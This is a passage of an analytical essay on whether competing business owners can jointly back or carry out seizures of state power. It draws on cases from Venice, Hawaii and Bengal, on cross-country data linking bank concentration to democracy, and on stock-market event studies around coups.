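These cases cannot show how often owners support coups, because historians remember them for the support, or alleged support, of business. Suppose owners face a serious threat on 200 occasions and back a coup on ten of them. A history of those ten coups would show business support every time, although owners gave it on only 5 percent of the occasions. It would omit the other 190, including those when somebody suggested a plot that nobody pursued and those when owners fought a government only with lawyers and advertisements.

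Other plots may be missing from the record because nobody exposed them. Historians know what Göring told the industrialists largely because Germany lost a war and prosecutors went through Krupp's files. Economists have also studied share prices for Germany and Chile, which provide evidence that does not depend on such files. The documented cases show that business leaders can jointly support a seizure of power by others, but not how often they would do so or how often rivalry has stopped them.

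| Case | What owners feared | Who combined | Who stayed out | Who supplied force | Who ruled afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1932–33 | Unions, communism, lasting losses in heavy industry | A minority before Hitler took office; about 25 industrialists at the February meeting | Reusch and most other Ruhr leaders refused to sign the November petition | Nazi storm troopers and the police | Hitler |
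| United States, 1933–34 (alleged) | Inflation after the end of the gold standard | MacGuire and Clark, by Butler's account; wider backing unproven | Butler, who reported the approach | Nobody; the plan called for 500,000 veterans | Roosevelt stayed in office |
| Chile, 1972–73 | Loss of factories, farms, banks and mines | Truckers, shopkeepers, professionals and the main business associations | American companies that ITT did not expect to join in economic disruption | The armed forces | A junta under Pinochet |
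| Venezuela, 2002 | Land and oil laws, dismissals at the state oil company | The business federation, the union confederation and rebel officers | Baduel from the start; Ortega after Chávez's arrest | Officers who soon abandoned Carmona | Carmona for less than two days, then Chávez again |

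## Merchants and companies that took power themselves

In Venice, Hawaii and Bengal, merchants and their allies became the government themselves, rather than only paying for someone else to seize power. They ruled for years in Hawaii and Bengal, and for centuries in Venice.

### Venice closes its Great Council

Venice's head of state, the Doge, held office for life, and until 1032 most Doges came from three families. Puga and Trefler (2014), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, trace how merchants who had grown rich from long-distance trade stopped Doges from choosing their successors. After a mob killed the Doge in 1172, leading merchant families set up a parliament, the Great Council, which took over most of the office's powers.

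People without money could also get rich from this trade, through a contract called the colleganza. In the simplest version, an investor in Venice supplied all the capital, and a travelling merchant took the goods abroad, traded them and kept a quarter of the profit. If the voyage lost money, the investor bore the loss. Zaccaria Stagnario, the grandson of a freed slave, sailed to Constantinople under one of these contracts in 1199. By 1207 he was rich enough to finance other people's voyages.

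New fortunes brought new families into the Great Council. Puga and Trefler compiled 8,178 names from the surviving membership lists for 1261 to 1296. In the earliest lists, 162 families were represented, and 21 of them held half the seats. By the mid-1290s, 47 of the 162 had lost all their seats, while 50 new families held 13 percent of the seats. Even the Falier family, which had produced two Doges, had dropped from sixth place to seventeenth.

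The established families tried to protect their position with four motions between 1286 and 1296, all of which failed. They succeeded on 28 February 1297, when a new law let anyone who had sat in the Great Council in the previous four years keep his seat if he got 12 votes in the Council of Forty. Older, powerful families controlled this smaller body. Newcomers faced much higher barriers, and later laws raised them further. From 1323, only men whose fathers and grandfathers had been members could join.

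The new nobility then took over the most valuable trade, in goods such as silk, spices and bullion, which travelled in convoys of fast ships called galleys. In the 1320s the state began to organise these convoys itself and auction the use of each galley to nobles only. A law of 1324 also barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth, which shut out anyone who was still poor.

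To see who lost, Puga and Trefler read 2,833 commercial documents and identified 381 colleganza contracts. Commoners, whom they define as merchants with no family in the Great Council from 1261 to 1323, took part in 51 percent of the contracts from 1241–61 and 27 percent of those from 1310–23. Only one of the 34 contracts that survive from 1324–42 involved a commoner. All 34 came from a single notary, who might have had unusual clients, but commoners' share of his contracts also fell, from 7 of 44 before the law to 1 of 34 after it. These numbers are small, but they fit the laws' purpose.

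The closure is good evidence that merchants who compete for the same cargoes can agree to monopolise a state. It is weaker evidence about coups, because the merchants already governed Venice and changed its laws by voting. The closest modern equivalent is an executive coup.

### How rival families kept the bargain

The families voted openly, so they did not have to trust each other with a secret, but their opponents did. The dangers that make a business plot fragile therefore helped the merchants in power. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and 11 associates planned to force their way into the council chamber and probably to kill some of its members. Somebody overheard them, and the authorities executed all twelve. In 1310 a defector gave away an armed revolt the night before it began, and a storm then cut communications between the two groups of rebels.

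Puga and Trefler explain the timing of the closure with a model in which the richest merchants close the council once they are strong enough to defeat a revolt. For example, suppose each council member counts for three people in a fight, because the council controls the state's forces. If members are 10 percent of the population and the merchants who hope to join them are 40 percent, the council would lose 30 to 40. If members are 15 percent and those merchants are 35 percent, the council would win 45 to 35 and could safely exclude them. The poor stay out of the fight because they had little chance of a seat.

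Restricting trade is more dangerous because it hurts everyone outside the council, including the poor. The 15 percent would now face the other 85 percent and lose by 45 to 85. To be safe, the council has to grow to 25 percent of the population. The two sides are then equal at 75, and the model assumes that a revolt would fail. The council can grow by admitting the newly rich, who would otherwise be the natural leaders of a revolt.

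The Great Council grew from an average of 415 members before the closure to about 950 by 1323. By then it included 257 families, 107 of which had held no seats in the mid-1290s. In 1310 the Great Council created the Council of Ten to hunt down supporters of that year's revolt, and by 1319 the Ten had their own police force. In 1355 the Ten quickly defeated the Doge's attempt to overthrow the Great Council.

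The model explains how the families kept outsiders from rebelling, but not why the families did not turn on each other. The rules for electing the Doge, analysed in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2019), may be part of the reason. From 1268, nine rounds of lotteries and votes each produced a committee. The last committee had 41 electors, and a candidate needed 25 of their votes to become Doge. No family could have more than one member on any committee, and a nominee's relatives could not vote on him.

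Molinari considers an assembly split into two factions, as the Venetian nobility was split into "old" and "new" houses. A faction with 40 percent of the members would lose every election by simple majority. If nine electors drawn by lot chose the winner instead, the faction would hold a majority of the electors about 27 percent of the time. A faction that expects to win some elections has less reason to fight over the ones it loses. Molinari argues that such rules could keep any one family from taking over and turning the republic into a hereditary monarchy. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) also find that the procedure gave minorities a chance, and suggest that this may have helped the republic last so long.

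Smith and Al-Bawwab (2016) argue in *Constraining Elites* that the Venetian rules were self-enforcing because they gave members of the elite good reason to watch and restrain one another. In this respect the nobility resembled the stable ruling groups in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

Money and marriage also held the families together. In 1504 the Priuli and Pesaro families jointly controlled all three galleys in the convoy to Flanders. A marriage had linked them in 1499, and when the husband died, his widow married his brother. Control of a convoy made it easier to fix prices. In 1506 one merchant instructed his son to collude with the other galley operators, first to push down the price of wool in Valencia and then to push it up in Venice.

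The bargain did not make the families equal. By 1495–1529, twelve of them accounted for half the shares in the galley trade, and none of the families that first entered the council during the closure became important in the marriage network. Many nobles were poor, but they used their votes in the Great Council to reserve government jobs for themselves.

Merchant families could also fail to keep such a bargain, as they did in Genoa, Venice's great rival. Greif (1997), in *Self-enforcing Political System and Economic Growth*, finds that cooperation among the Genoese depended for about a century on outside pressures such as a military threat. Molinari writes that strife between Genoa's older and newer ruling families often left the city partly under foreign control before a reform in 1528. Rivalry could therefore keep merchants from ruling together, but the Venetians found ways to manage it.

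### Hawaii, 1893

The men who overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy acted much faster than the Venetians, and against a government that was not their own. Greenspan recounts for History.com that under King Kalakaua, a free-trade agreement with the United States greatly benefited sugar planters, who came to control about four-fifths of the farmland. In 1887 an armed movement, largely of white residents, forced the king to accept a constitution that limited his powers. On 14 January 1893 his successor, Queen Liliuokalani, tried to introduce a new constitution that would restore the monarch's powers, but her ministers persuaded her to back down.

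Thirteen businessmen and lawyers, the Committee of Safety, had already decided to remove the queen. According to NVLC Hawaii's *Hawaiian monarchy overthrown territory of Hawaii*, they were six citizens of the kingdom, five Americans, a Scot and a German, and they wanted the United States to annex Hawaii. On 16 January the American minister, John L. Stevens, had marines and armed sailors from the cruiser *Boston* land in Honolulu. The next day the committee deposed the queen and set up a provisional government under Sanford Dole, a judge.

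Secrecy mattered little, because the affair took three days and the government knew about it. The head of the police wanted to arrest the committee, but the queen's ministers refused, partly because they feared a clash with the Americans.

Americans disagreed about how much the troops had contributed. American Heritage's *1893 One Hundred Years Ago* (2024) counts about 160 marines and says they joined the coup only unofficially. President Grover Cleveland, who took office that March and withdrew the annexation treaty, argued in his *Message Regarding Hawaiian Annexation*, sent to Congress in December, that the queen would never have yielded without them. A Senate committee under John Tyler Morgan, a supporter of annexation, concluded the next year that the troops had been neutral. But even neutral troops could have helped the plotters, since the queen's ministers could not be sure they would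 stay out of a fight.

Sugar owners disagreed about whether the United States should annex Hawaii. Cleveland's special commissioner reported that planters were behind the push for annexation, but the California sugar magnate Claus Spreckels, who had large interests in the islands, came to oppose it. According to Adler's *Claus Spreckels and the Hawaiian Revolution of 1893*, Spreckels at first seemed to favour the annexationists but changed sides when he realised that American law would end the contract labour system, which bound plantation workers to an employer for a fixed term.

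His opponents gave the same explanation. William Brewster Oleson, a school principal who was about to lobby Congress for annexation, told a newspaper that Spreckels had "purely business interests" at heart. The article, which Nupepa's *Annexation movement is practically unanimous* (2018) reproduces, also quotes Oleson's claim that the movement was nearly unanimous, but Cleveland's commissioner found that most people in the islands opposed annexation.

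Planters also had a reason to favour annexation. In 1890 the United States had removed its tariff on raw sugar from other countries, which ended Hawaii's advantage, and had begun paying American growers up to two cents a pound. But planters could still disagree about annexation, depending on how many contract workers they would have to replace. Suppose a Hawaiian plantation produced 5,000 tons a year, so that annexation would bring it $200,000 a year in these payments, and replacing each contract worker cost an extra $120 a year. The plantation would gain $20,000 a year from annexation if it had 1,500 contract workers, but lose $40,000 a year if it had 2,000.

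People who trust competition would expect this sort of conflict, but it did not save the monarchy. Cleveland counted only 32 days between the start of the scheme and the treaty's arrival in the Senate, and the Hawaiian commissioners spent 15 of those travelling. Adler thinks Spreckels may have delayed annexation, which happened in 1898. In the meantime the provisional government refused Cleveland's request to restore the queen and turned itself into a republic. By 1897 it no longer relied on American marines. In a memorial reproduced in Teaching American History's *The annexation of Hawaii*, its opponents complained that the new government's own armed forces had held them in subjection since the coup.

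Hawaii is therefore a strong counterexample to the claim that business leaders cannot seize a state together. Men from separate businesses agreed to overthrow a government, did so within days, and helped to run the country for five years. A defender of the claim could object that lawyers did much of the organising and that Spreckels was not on the committee. However, a coup that needs only a few owners to agree can succeed even if the others disagree.

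### The East India Company in Bengal

The East India Company's charter of 1600 gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia, so it did not need to agree with a rival. A second English company appeared in 1698, and the two merged about ten years later. The Company also competed with the French, which gave it a reason to build forts and hire soldiers. The politician Edmund Burke called it "a state in the guise of a merchant". The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) describes how one of its forts grew into the city of Madras, where the Company minted coins and shared some of its trade revenue with local rulers.

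In 1757 Robert Clive led about 3,000 of the Company's soldiers against the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, who had perhaps 50,000. Most of the ruler's army did not fight, because one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, had agreed to change sides in return for the throne. The Jagat Seths, the leading bankers in Bengal, were also in the plot. So a trading company and a banking house colluded to overthrow a government, although they were not rivals for the same business.

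The Company put Mir Jafar on the throne and removed him three years later when he could not pay what he had promised. In 1764 it defeated an alliance of Indian rulers, and the next year the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which then paid for the army that kept it in power.

*AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026), a Bloomberg column by Gautam Mukunda republished by ThePrint, puts the Company's army at about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. The soldiers swore their oath to the Company rather than the Crown. Common Dreams' *Break up big tech*, reporting on an essay by the historian William Dalrymple, gives more than 200,000. Both figures are for the army at its later size, and the Company had conquered Bengal with a far smaller one.

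Britain was slow to take control of the Company. Mukunda writes that in the 1770s nearly a quarter of the House of Commons owned stock in the Company or were paid by it. He adds that the Company raised taxes during the Bengal famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people. Parliament's best opportunity came in 1772, when the Company ran short of cash and asked for a loan. An act of 1773 put the Company under some supervision in return for the money, and another in 1784 gave a government board authority over its political decisions.

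The House of Commons then impeached Warren Hastings, who had governed Bengal for the Company, but the House of Lords acquitted him in 1795 after a seven-year trial. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading altogether in 1833. In 1858, after a major rebellion in India, the Crown took over the Company's territory and army. The takeover came 85 years after the first act and 93 years after the Company began collecting Bengal's taxes.

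### The comparison with AI companies

Mukunda sees the Company as a warning about what AI companies could become. He points out that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind attended a recent G7 summit, where national leaders treated them like peers. He grants that no AI company has a quarter of a million soldiers, but suggests that drones might make so many unnecessary.

In DT Next's *How the worlds most powerful company was dismantled*, Dalrymple similarly likens the Company's spending on Parliament to the political spending of technology companies. He thinks governments can still break up corporate power but lack the courage to do so. StratNews Global summarises an essay by the political scientist Allison Stanger, who argues that AI companies are taking over government functions in information, infrastructure and money.

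The East India Company's history shows that one company can govern millions of people and that the state that chartered it may take generations to respond. But the Company conquered Bengal, where its governors were several months' voyage from London, with troops its charter allowed it to raise. In Britain it had to rely on money and friends in Parliament, and it lost its independence once politicians decided to act. The leading American AI companies have much of their staff and computing hardware within reach of their own government's police. The closest parallel would be an AI company that took over a weak foreign country, or one whose technology gave it the armed force at home that the Company had only abroad.

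### What still protects a large modern state

A defender of the original claim can point out that none of these governments looked much like a large modern democracy. Venice was a city that merchants already ran. Hawaii had about 90,000 people, a small royal guard and a foreign warship in its harbour. Bengal probably had at least twice as many people as Britain, but its ruler's own commander and bankers betrayed him. To take over the United States or Germany today, business leaders would have to win over or defeat a large professional army, probably without help from a stronger foreign power.

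An army that refuses to take part in a coup is a good reason to expect the plotters to fail, but it has little to do with competition, because the army would protect the state just as well if all the plotters were friends. Anyone who defends the competition argument this way has given up the claim that rivals cannot combine, and is now claiming that they cannot overpower a strong state.

Competition between industries might still make it harder for business leaders to seize power together. Most of the leading Venetian families had made their money in long-distance trade, and the Hawaiian economy depended on sugar, so a few owners in one industry could dominate each country. A large modern economy has many industries with opposed interests, and none is nearly as important as sugar was to Hawaii. This supports the weak form of the claim, but would support it much less if one industry came to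 produce most of a country's wealth.

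## What cross-country and stock-market data show

If business leaders find it easier to combine when a few companies dominate the economy, countries should tend to become less democratic as their economies become more concentrated. Katic and Mizruchi tested this prediction with data on 120 countries from 1988 to 2010. Most countries lacked figures for some of those years, so the main analysis covers 1,747 country-years, such as Pakistan in 1995.

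They measured concentration by the share of a country's commercial bank assets held by its three largest banks. They had figures on banking for many more countries than on industry, and bankers have often been at the centre of networks of shared directors. They measured democracy with the Polity IV score, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic) and depends on how a country chooses its leaders, what limits those leaders face, and how freely groups can compete for power.

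### Concentration and the level of democracy

In the raw data, full banking concentration is associated with a democracy score 7.5 points lower than no concentration. But countries with concentrated banking may be less democratic for other reasons. Katic and Mizruchi therefore gave each country its own constant, called a fixed effect, which accounts for anything about the country that stays the same, such as its geography or colonial past. The analysis therefore compares Pakistan in one year with Pakistan in another, rather than with Norway.

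They also included the previous year's democracy score, because countries seldom change much from one year to the next, and controlled for income, growth, inequality, natural resources, literacy, conflict and a few other factors. In simplified form, their model is

democracy this year = *γ* × democracy last year + *β* × concentration last year + controls + country constant.

They estimated *β* at −0.779, with a standard error of 0.389, and *γ* at 0.741. A rise in concentration from zero to one would therefore lower the democracy score by 0.779 points a year later. About 74 percent of that loss would carry over into the following year, when high concentration would lower the score again. If concentration stayed high, the total effect would be

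−0.779 × (1 + 0.741 + 0.741² + …) = −0.779 / (1 − 0.741) ≈ −3.0.

A rise of one standard deviation, or 0.195, is more realistic than a move from zero to full concentration, which no country makes. This is roughly what would happen if the three largest banks raised their share from 60 to 79.5 percent. It would lower the democracy score by about 0.15 points after a year and 0.59 in the long run, on a scale that spans 20 points.

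| Model | Effect of going from zero to full concentration | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw comparison | −7.52 | −1.47 |
| With country fixed effects | −4.61 | −0.90 |
| With controls and last year's score, after one year | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| The same model, in the long run | −3.01 | −0.59 |

The effect is small, and the estimate is not very precise. The 95 percent confidence interval for *β* runs from about −1.5 to almost zero. A one-standard-deviation change in concentration is also larger than the usual variation within a single country, because the standard deviation includes differences between countries.

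Katic and Mizruchi think the true effect could be about twice as large, partly because most of the countries they studied had similar levels of concentration. That reason is not convincing, because a narrow range of values weakens a correlation but does not normally make the line less steep.

Katic and Mizruchi's result also depends somewhat on how they measured concentration. When they used the share of the three largest manufacturers instead of the three largest banks, the effect was still negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same happened with two other sets of bank figures. These tests had far fewer observations, between 278 and 759. When they filled in missing years by interpolation and dropped most of the controls, all three effects became marginally significant. An effect this small may be detectable only with a lot of data, but interpolated years are partly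 guesses.

A more basic problem is that bank concentration is a stand-in for business unity, and the two can move in opposite directions. Katic and Mizruchi acknowledge that this happened in the United States, where the largest banks' share of assets grew while companies shared fewer directors. The effect also looked weaker in richer countries, though the difference was only marginally significant. Their results are therefore least informative about the rich democracies that people usually have in mind when they ask whether business leaders could seize a state.

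Katic and Mizruchi did not study coups either. A democracy score can fall because a government restricts opposition parties or courts weaken, even if no business leader wanted this. If concentration does reduce democracy slightly, that is mild evidence against relying on competition to protect democracy, but it does not show whether rivals could agree to seize power.

### Whether autocrats create concentration

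Concentration could be associated with less democracy because autocrats create it. A ruler can control three banks more easily than three hundred. Katic and Mizruchi cite Victor Menaldo's finding that governments in weak states can manipulate financial markets to make them more concentrated, and that politicians rather than bankers are in charge when this happens.

One of Katic and Mizruchi's examples is the United States, which had 338 banks in 1818 and 27,864 in 1914, and extended voting rights over the same period. They suggest that bankers had little reason to undermine democracy, because populist politicians who depended on farmers' votes supported small banks. But if voters kept the banks small, then democracy was limiting concentration, and the example may illustrate that causal direction better than it illustrates their theory.

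Their other example is South Korea, where the hundred largest firms' share of manufacturing sales fell from 46.2 percent in 1981 to 38.5 percent in 1987. The country's democracy score rose from −5 to 1 over those years and reached 6 by 1990. But the mass protests of June 1987, which forced the government to accept direct presidential elections, are a more obvious explanation for the change.

Katic and Mizruchi tested for reverse causation. They found that more democratic countries later had less concentrated banking, but judged this effect much smaller than the effect of banking concentration on democracy. Their comparison is uneven because it sets the effect of moving across the whole concentration scale against the effect of moving one point on the democracy scale.

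A one-standard-deviation rise in concentration lowers democracy by 0.02 to 0.07 standard deviations, depending on how many years pass in between, while a one-standard-deviation rise in democracy lowers concentration by roughly 0.03 to 0.12. On this scale, the effect of democracy on concentration looks at least as large, although it becomes less statistically certain after five years.

Katic and Mizruchi also used inflation as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes concentration but affects democracy only through that change. They again found that concentration had a negative effect on democracy. However, inflation can damage a government directly. In Chile in mid-1973, prices were rising at an annual rate of almost 1,600 percent, which reduced popular support for Allende regardless of what was happening to the banks. Katic and Mizruchi accept that inflation is an imperfect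 instrument and that they could not rule out reverse causation.

### Connections and corruption

If business leaders weaken democracy by influencing politicians, concentration should harm democracy more where they have more influence. Katic and Mizruchi tested this by dividing countries into those above and below the world average on three measures: how much of the stock market consisted of companies with ties to politicians, how corrupt the country was according to experts, and how many companies said in a survey that they lobbied.

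Moving from zero to full concentration had an effect of −2.2 points after a year in countries with above-average corruption, and an effect close to zero in less corrupt countries. The corresponding figures for political connections were −0.86, which was only marginally significant, and −0.03. Lobbying made no clear difference.

Katic and Mizruchi call these results tentative because each group contained only 214 to 591 country-years. As a rough check, the gap between more and less corrupt countries is about twice its standard error, while the gap for political connections is only about 1.3 times and could easily be chance. Many of the least corrupt countries are long-established democracies whose score is 10 nearly every year, so nothing could have much effect on it. This may also explain the gap for corruption.

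### How event studies work

Country-level statistics cannot show who expected to gain from a particular seizure of power. Economists can get better evidence from an event study, which measures how a company's share price responds to news. A share's price reflects what investors think the company will earn, so a sudden rise after a coup suggests that they expect the new rulers to be good for its profits.

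Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the event, so economists estimate how the share would have moved anyway and subtract this from its actual movement. If a share usually moves in step with the market, and it rises by 7 percent in a week when the market rises by 2 percent, its abnormal return is 5 percent.

The method works best when the event is a surprise. Suppose a company would be worth $100 million if the present government survived and $200 million if a coup removed it. Investors who see a 10 percent chance of a coup will value the company at $110 million. If they hear of a secret decision that raises the chance to 60 percent, they will value it at $160 million. When the coup succeeds, the value rises by another $40 million, so someone who looked only at the day of the coup would miss more than half of the gain.

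### Companies with ties to the Nazis

For *Betting on Hitler* (2008), Ferguson and Voth collected monthly share prices for 751 companies on the Berlin stock exchange from April 1932 to May 1933. They identified businessmen who had given money to the Nazi party, to Hitler or to Göring, or who had helped the party politically, for example by signing the petition of November 1932. They then found 115 companies, about one in seven, that had at least one of these men on their management or supervisory board. These companies were much larger than the others and made up more than half of the market's total value.

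Leading businessmen often sat on several supervisory boards, so one Nazi sympathiser could connect many companies to the party even if his fellow directors disliked it. The figure therefore does not show that half of German business supported Hitler, and it is compatible with Turner's view that the party had few major donors in big business.

From November 1932 to January 1933, shares in the connected companies did about as well as the rest. Over the next two months, they rose by an average of 7.2 percent, while shares in unconnected companies rose by 0.2 percent. After allowing for differences such as size and dividends, Ferguson and Voth estimated the advantage at 5 to 8 percent.

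Most of the connected companies' advantage appeared between 10 February and 10 March, when the government suspended civil liberties and won its election. These companies had also done better than others in the summer of 1932, when the Nazis won 37 percent of the vote, but they lost about half that gain after talks to bring Hitler into government failed. This timing is good evidence that investors were responding to his political prospects.

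Ferguson and Voth checked several other explanations. The advantage hardly changed when they allowed for the possibility that investors were buying shares in arms manufacturers because they expected Germany to rearm. It was still about 6.5 percent when Ferguson and Voth left out companies whose only known tie was the meeting of 20 February, which took place after Hitler had become chancellor.

The gains were large compared with what the companies had paid. The average connected company gained about three million marks in market value, as much as the election fund that Schacht proposed at the meeting. IG Farben gave 400,000 marks, and Ferguson and Voth attribute about 86 million marks of its later rise to its Nazi ties. That figure is only a rough guide because it applies the average effect to a single company.

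Investors seem to have expected the new government to favour its business allies rather than help business as a whole. The German market rose 12 percent between mid-January and June, about as much as the British market and far less than the American one. This suggests that competition can push business leaders towards a likely dictator as well as keep them from acting together. If a steelmaker's rival befriends a party that is about to take power, the steelmaker has good reason to do the same, even if both would have preferred another government.

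Share prices cannot show whether these companies had planned to end democracy, or whether they got what investors expected. Ferguson and Voth leave open how many of the connections eventually benefited the companies.

### Santiago share prices under Allende and Pinochet

In Chile, investors reacted to a threat to owners in general. In *Institution shocks and economic outcomes* (2018), Girardi and Bowles studied share prices on the Santiago stock exchange around Allende's election in 1970 and the coup of 1973. According to their summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Allende, Pinochet, and the stock market* (2018), Allende's unexpected victory halved share prices, and the coup raised them by 80 percent. If nothing else had changed between the two events, a share worth 100 escudos before the election would have fallen to 50 and then risen to 90.

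These effects are much larger than the 5 to 8 percent that German companies gained from Nazi ties, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Ferguson and Voth compared some companies with others, while Girardi and Bowles measured a change in the whole market. Girardi and Bowles attribute both market movements to Allende's challenge to private property, which supports the view that a threat to all property can give rival owners a common interest. Investors may also have been relieved that the strikes and political deadlock were over, which would have raised prices even if they had not feared for their property.

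Although share prices rose, *The Influence of Pinochet on the Chilean Miracle* (Escalante, 2022) found that Chile's income per head did much worse than a weighted average of similar countries for at least fifteen years after the coup. This finding depends on how closely that average matches how Chile would have done without Pinochet. If the match is roughly right, investors in 1973 were valuing the return of control to owners more than any general prosperity to come.

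Simon DeDeo, a researcher who did not take part in the study, said that the old share listings revealed "the fears of the bourgeois elite, and their taste for dictatorship", according to Santa Fe Institute's *Institution shocks spotlight effects changing economic institutions*. He is probably right about the fears. The taste for dictatorship is harder to infer, because an investor who was horrified by the coup could still expect it to increase profits and buy shares. The prices are even weaker evidence of who had plotted, because a small shareholder who had never met an army officer gained in the same proportion as an owner who had raised money to bring Allende down.

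### Secret decisions in Washington

Some investors appear to have known about coups in advance. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011) studied multinational companies that had lost property to foreign governments and stood to get it back if a US-backed coup succeeded. Slate gives the example of the United Fruit Company, which would regain its plantations in Guatemala.

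The economists chose coups that an intelligence agency or head of state had secretly authorised and that had a timeline based on CIA documents, according to an early draft quoted in Naked Capitalism's *How Much Are the NSA and CIA Front Running Markets* (2013). They could then test whether share prices moved on the dates of secret meetings and decisions.

In the four days after a coup was secretly authorised, a company that had lost all its property to nationalisation had an average abnormal return of 9 percent, which rose to more than 13 percent over sixteen days. The authorisations accounted for more of the total rise in share prices than the coups themselves, as in the example of the company whose value rises from $110 million to $160 million before the coup begins.

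In a 2009 draft, Dube and colleagues reported an average of only 1.5 percent over four days. That figure was for companies that had lost part of their property, so the two numbers are compatible if the typical company had lost about a sixth of its property. Changes in method between the versions may also explain some of the difference. They also found no effect for the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Newspapers had reported the preparations for that invasion, so its authorisation gave well-informed investors little advantage.

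Most likely, somebody who knew about the authorisations bought shares or told others to. It could have been an official, a company executive or a friend of either, and share prices alone cannot show which. They also do not show that the companies had asked for the coups. The US government made the decisions, and it had its own reasons for opposing these governments during the Cold War. Because of how the coups were selected, these results apply only to American-backed coups against governments that had nationalised property.

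The leaks complicate the earlier calculation that a single informer is enough to endanger a plot, because it assumes that the information reaches the government the plotters want to overthrow. An investor who hears of a coup that will double the value of his shares has a good reason to buy more and keep quiet, so a secret can spread quite widely among people who expect to profit from it. These investors also took much less risk than a plotter would, because the CIA and its local allies had already found people willing to fight.

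## Who commands armed force

Without the CIA's help, business leaders who wanted to overthrow their own government would have to win over its soldiers, who already have commanders.

### How soldiers choose a side

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains coups as coordination games, in which each person does best by doing what the others do. Soldiers therefore try to join the likely winner, as in Davidson's account. Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He found that plotters who could make their victory look certain were much more likely to win.

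A colonel deciding whether to join a coup might value keeping his post at 10 and facing prison or a firing squad at −100. He keeps his post if he picks the winning side and faces punishment if he picks the losing one. If the coup has a chance *p* of succeeding, joining it is worth 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) to him, and staying loyal is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*. He should join if *p* is above 0.5.

Some business leaders promise the officer a reward that doubles what a successful coup is worth to him, from 10 to 20. He should then join if he thinks the coup has more than about a 48 percent chance of success, so the bribe makes little difference. If he thinks the chance is only 30 percent, success would have to be worth about 157 to him, almost sixteen times the value of his post. But a radio broadcast that raised his estimate from 30 to 60 percent would win him over without a bribe.

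An officer can also take a bribe and then wait to see who wins, and the plotters cannot sue him. He would be more willing to join if he knew that other officers had taken bribes, but the plotters cannot tell him without putting those officers at risk. Bribery works best when plotters need to win over very few people, as in Bengal, where Clive's deal with one commander kept most of an army out of the battle.

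Singh studied ten coups in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 and classified coups by whether top officers, middle-ranking officers or ordinary soldiers launched them. Generals have an advantage because they can call other commanders to a meeting and present the coup as settled. Colonels usually have to seize a radio station. Business leaders can't call such a meeting, but they may own a broadcasting station. During the 2002 coup in Venezuela, private television channels reported that Chávez had resigned and showed films and cartoons while his supporters gathered in the streets, but loyal officers still found out what was happening.

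The correlation in Singh's statistics may overstate how much appearing to be in control matters, because plotters with a lot of support also find it easier to appear that way. His interviews help with this, because participants could explain how they had chosen a side. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* finds his case compelling and stresses how hard it is for soldiers to judge a coup's chances while it is under way.

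### Owners who faced the state alone

Rulers who control the police and courts can defeat even the richest business leaders. In October 2003, armed Russian agents boarded Mikhail Khodorkovsky's plane at a Siberian airport and arrested him. He ran the oil company Yukos, was the richest man in Russia, and had given money to opposition parties. The government claimed more than $20 billion in back taxes from Yukos and auctioned its main production subsidiary, which the state oil company Rosneft soon acquired. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison.

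Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Less than two weeks later, the authorities halted a share sale expected to raise about $37 billion for his payments company, Ant Group. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in 2021, and Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

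In November 2017, Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, had hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen detained, many of them in a luxury hotel in Riyadh. The authorities later said that they had obtained settlements worth more than $100 billion. The richest detainees commanded no troops. One detainee, Prince Miteb, had commanded the National Guard, but the king dismissed him on the first day of the arrests.

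Other owners may have stayed quiet out of rivalry or fear. Rivalry probably played some part in Russia. The owners of Sibneft, another oil company, had been merging it with Yukos but backed out after Khodorkovsky's arrest. But owners in unrelated industries, who had nothing to gain from his fall, did little more to help him, and the state got Yukos's main assets.

The same group of Russians had united in 1996, when a Communist looked likely to win the presidency. Boris Berezovsky and Vladimir Gusinsky put aside a bitter rivalry and joined Khodorkovsky and others in financing Boris Yeltsin's re-election. By 2003 both men had fled abroad to escape prosecution under Vladimir Putin. Business associations protested together when Khodorkovsky was arrested, but the protest faded after Putin refused to bargain and told people to stop the "hysteria". Since competition had not prevented a joint protest,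 fear better explains the silence that followed.

Fear also explains the other two cases better than competition does. Tencent, Alibaba's main rival, might have welcomed Ma's troubles, but regulators soon targeted Tencent too, and it pledged billions of dollars to the government's social programmes. The Saudi detainees could hardly organise a joint defence while each was negotiating for his own release.

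An owner who is thinking of resisting faces much the same choice as Singh's colonel. He is fairly safe if fifty others speak out with him, but could lose everything if he speaks out alone. After an arrest, he expects the others to keep quiet, so he does too. This would happen even if all the owners were friends. These cases are therefore good evidence that business leaders cannot defy a strong authoritarian state, but they do little to show that competition is the reason. In Chile, where Allende did not control Congress, the courts or the army, rival owners organised against him for years.

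### Armies that depend on a company

Governments are in a weaker position when their armed forces need something that only one company can supply. Elon Musk's SpaceX runs Starlink, a satellite internet service that Ukrainian forces have used since 2022 to communicate, aim artillery and fly drones. By mid-2025 SpaceX owned about two-thirds of all active satellites, according to a Reuters investigation published by Insurance Journal (2025), and an industry analyst said no existing system could replace Starlink.

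In the best-known example of his influence on the war, Musk denied Ukraine's military the Starlink connection it wanted for an attack on Russian ships near Crimea in September 2022. Walter Isaacson wrote in a 2023 biography that Musk had ordered Starlink to cut coverage there because he feared the attack could lead to nuclear retaliation. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had turned down a Ukrainian request to provide service there. Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed.

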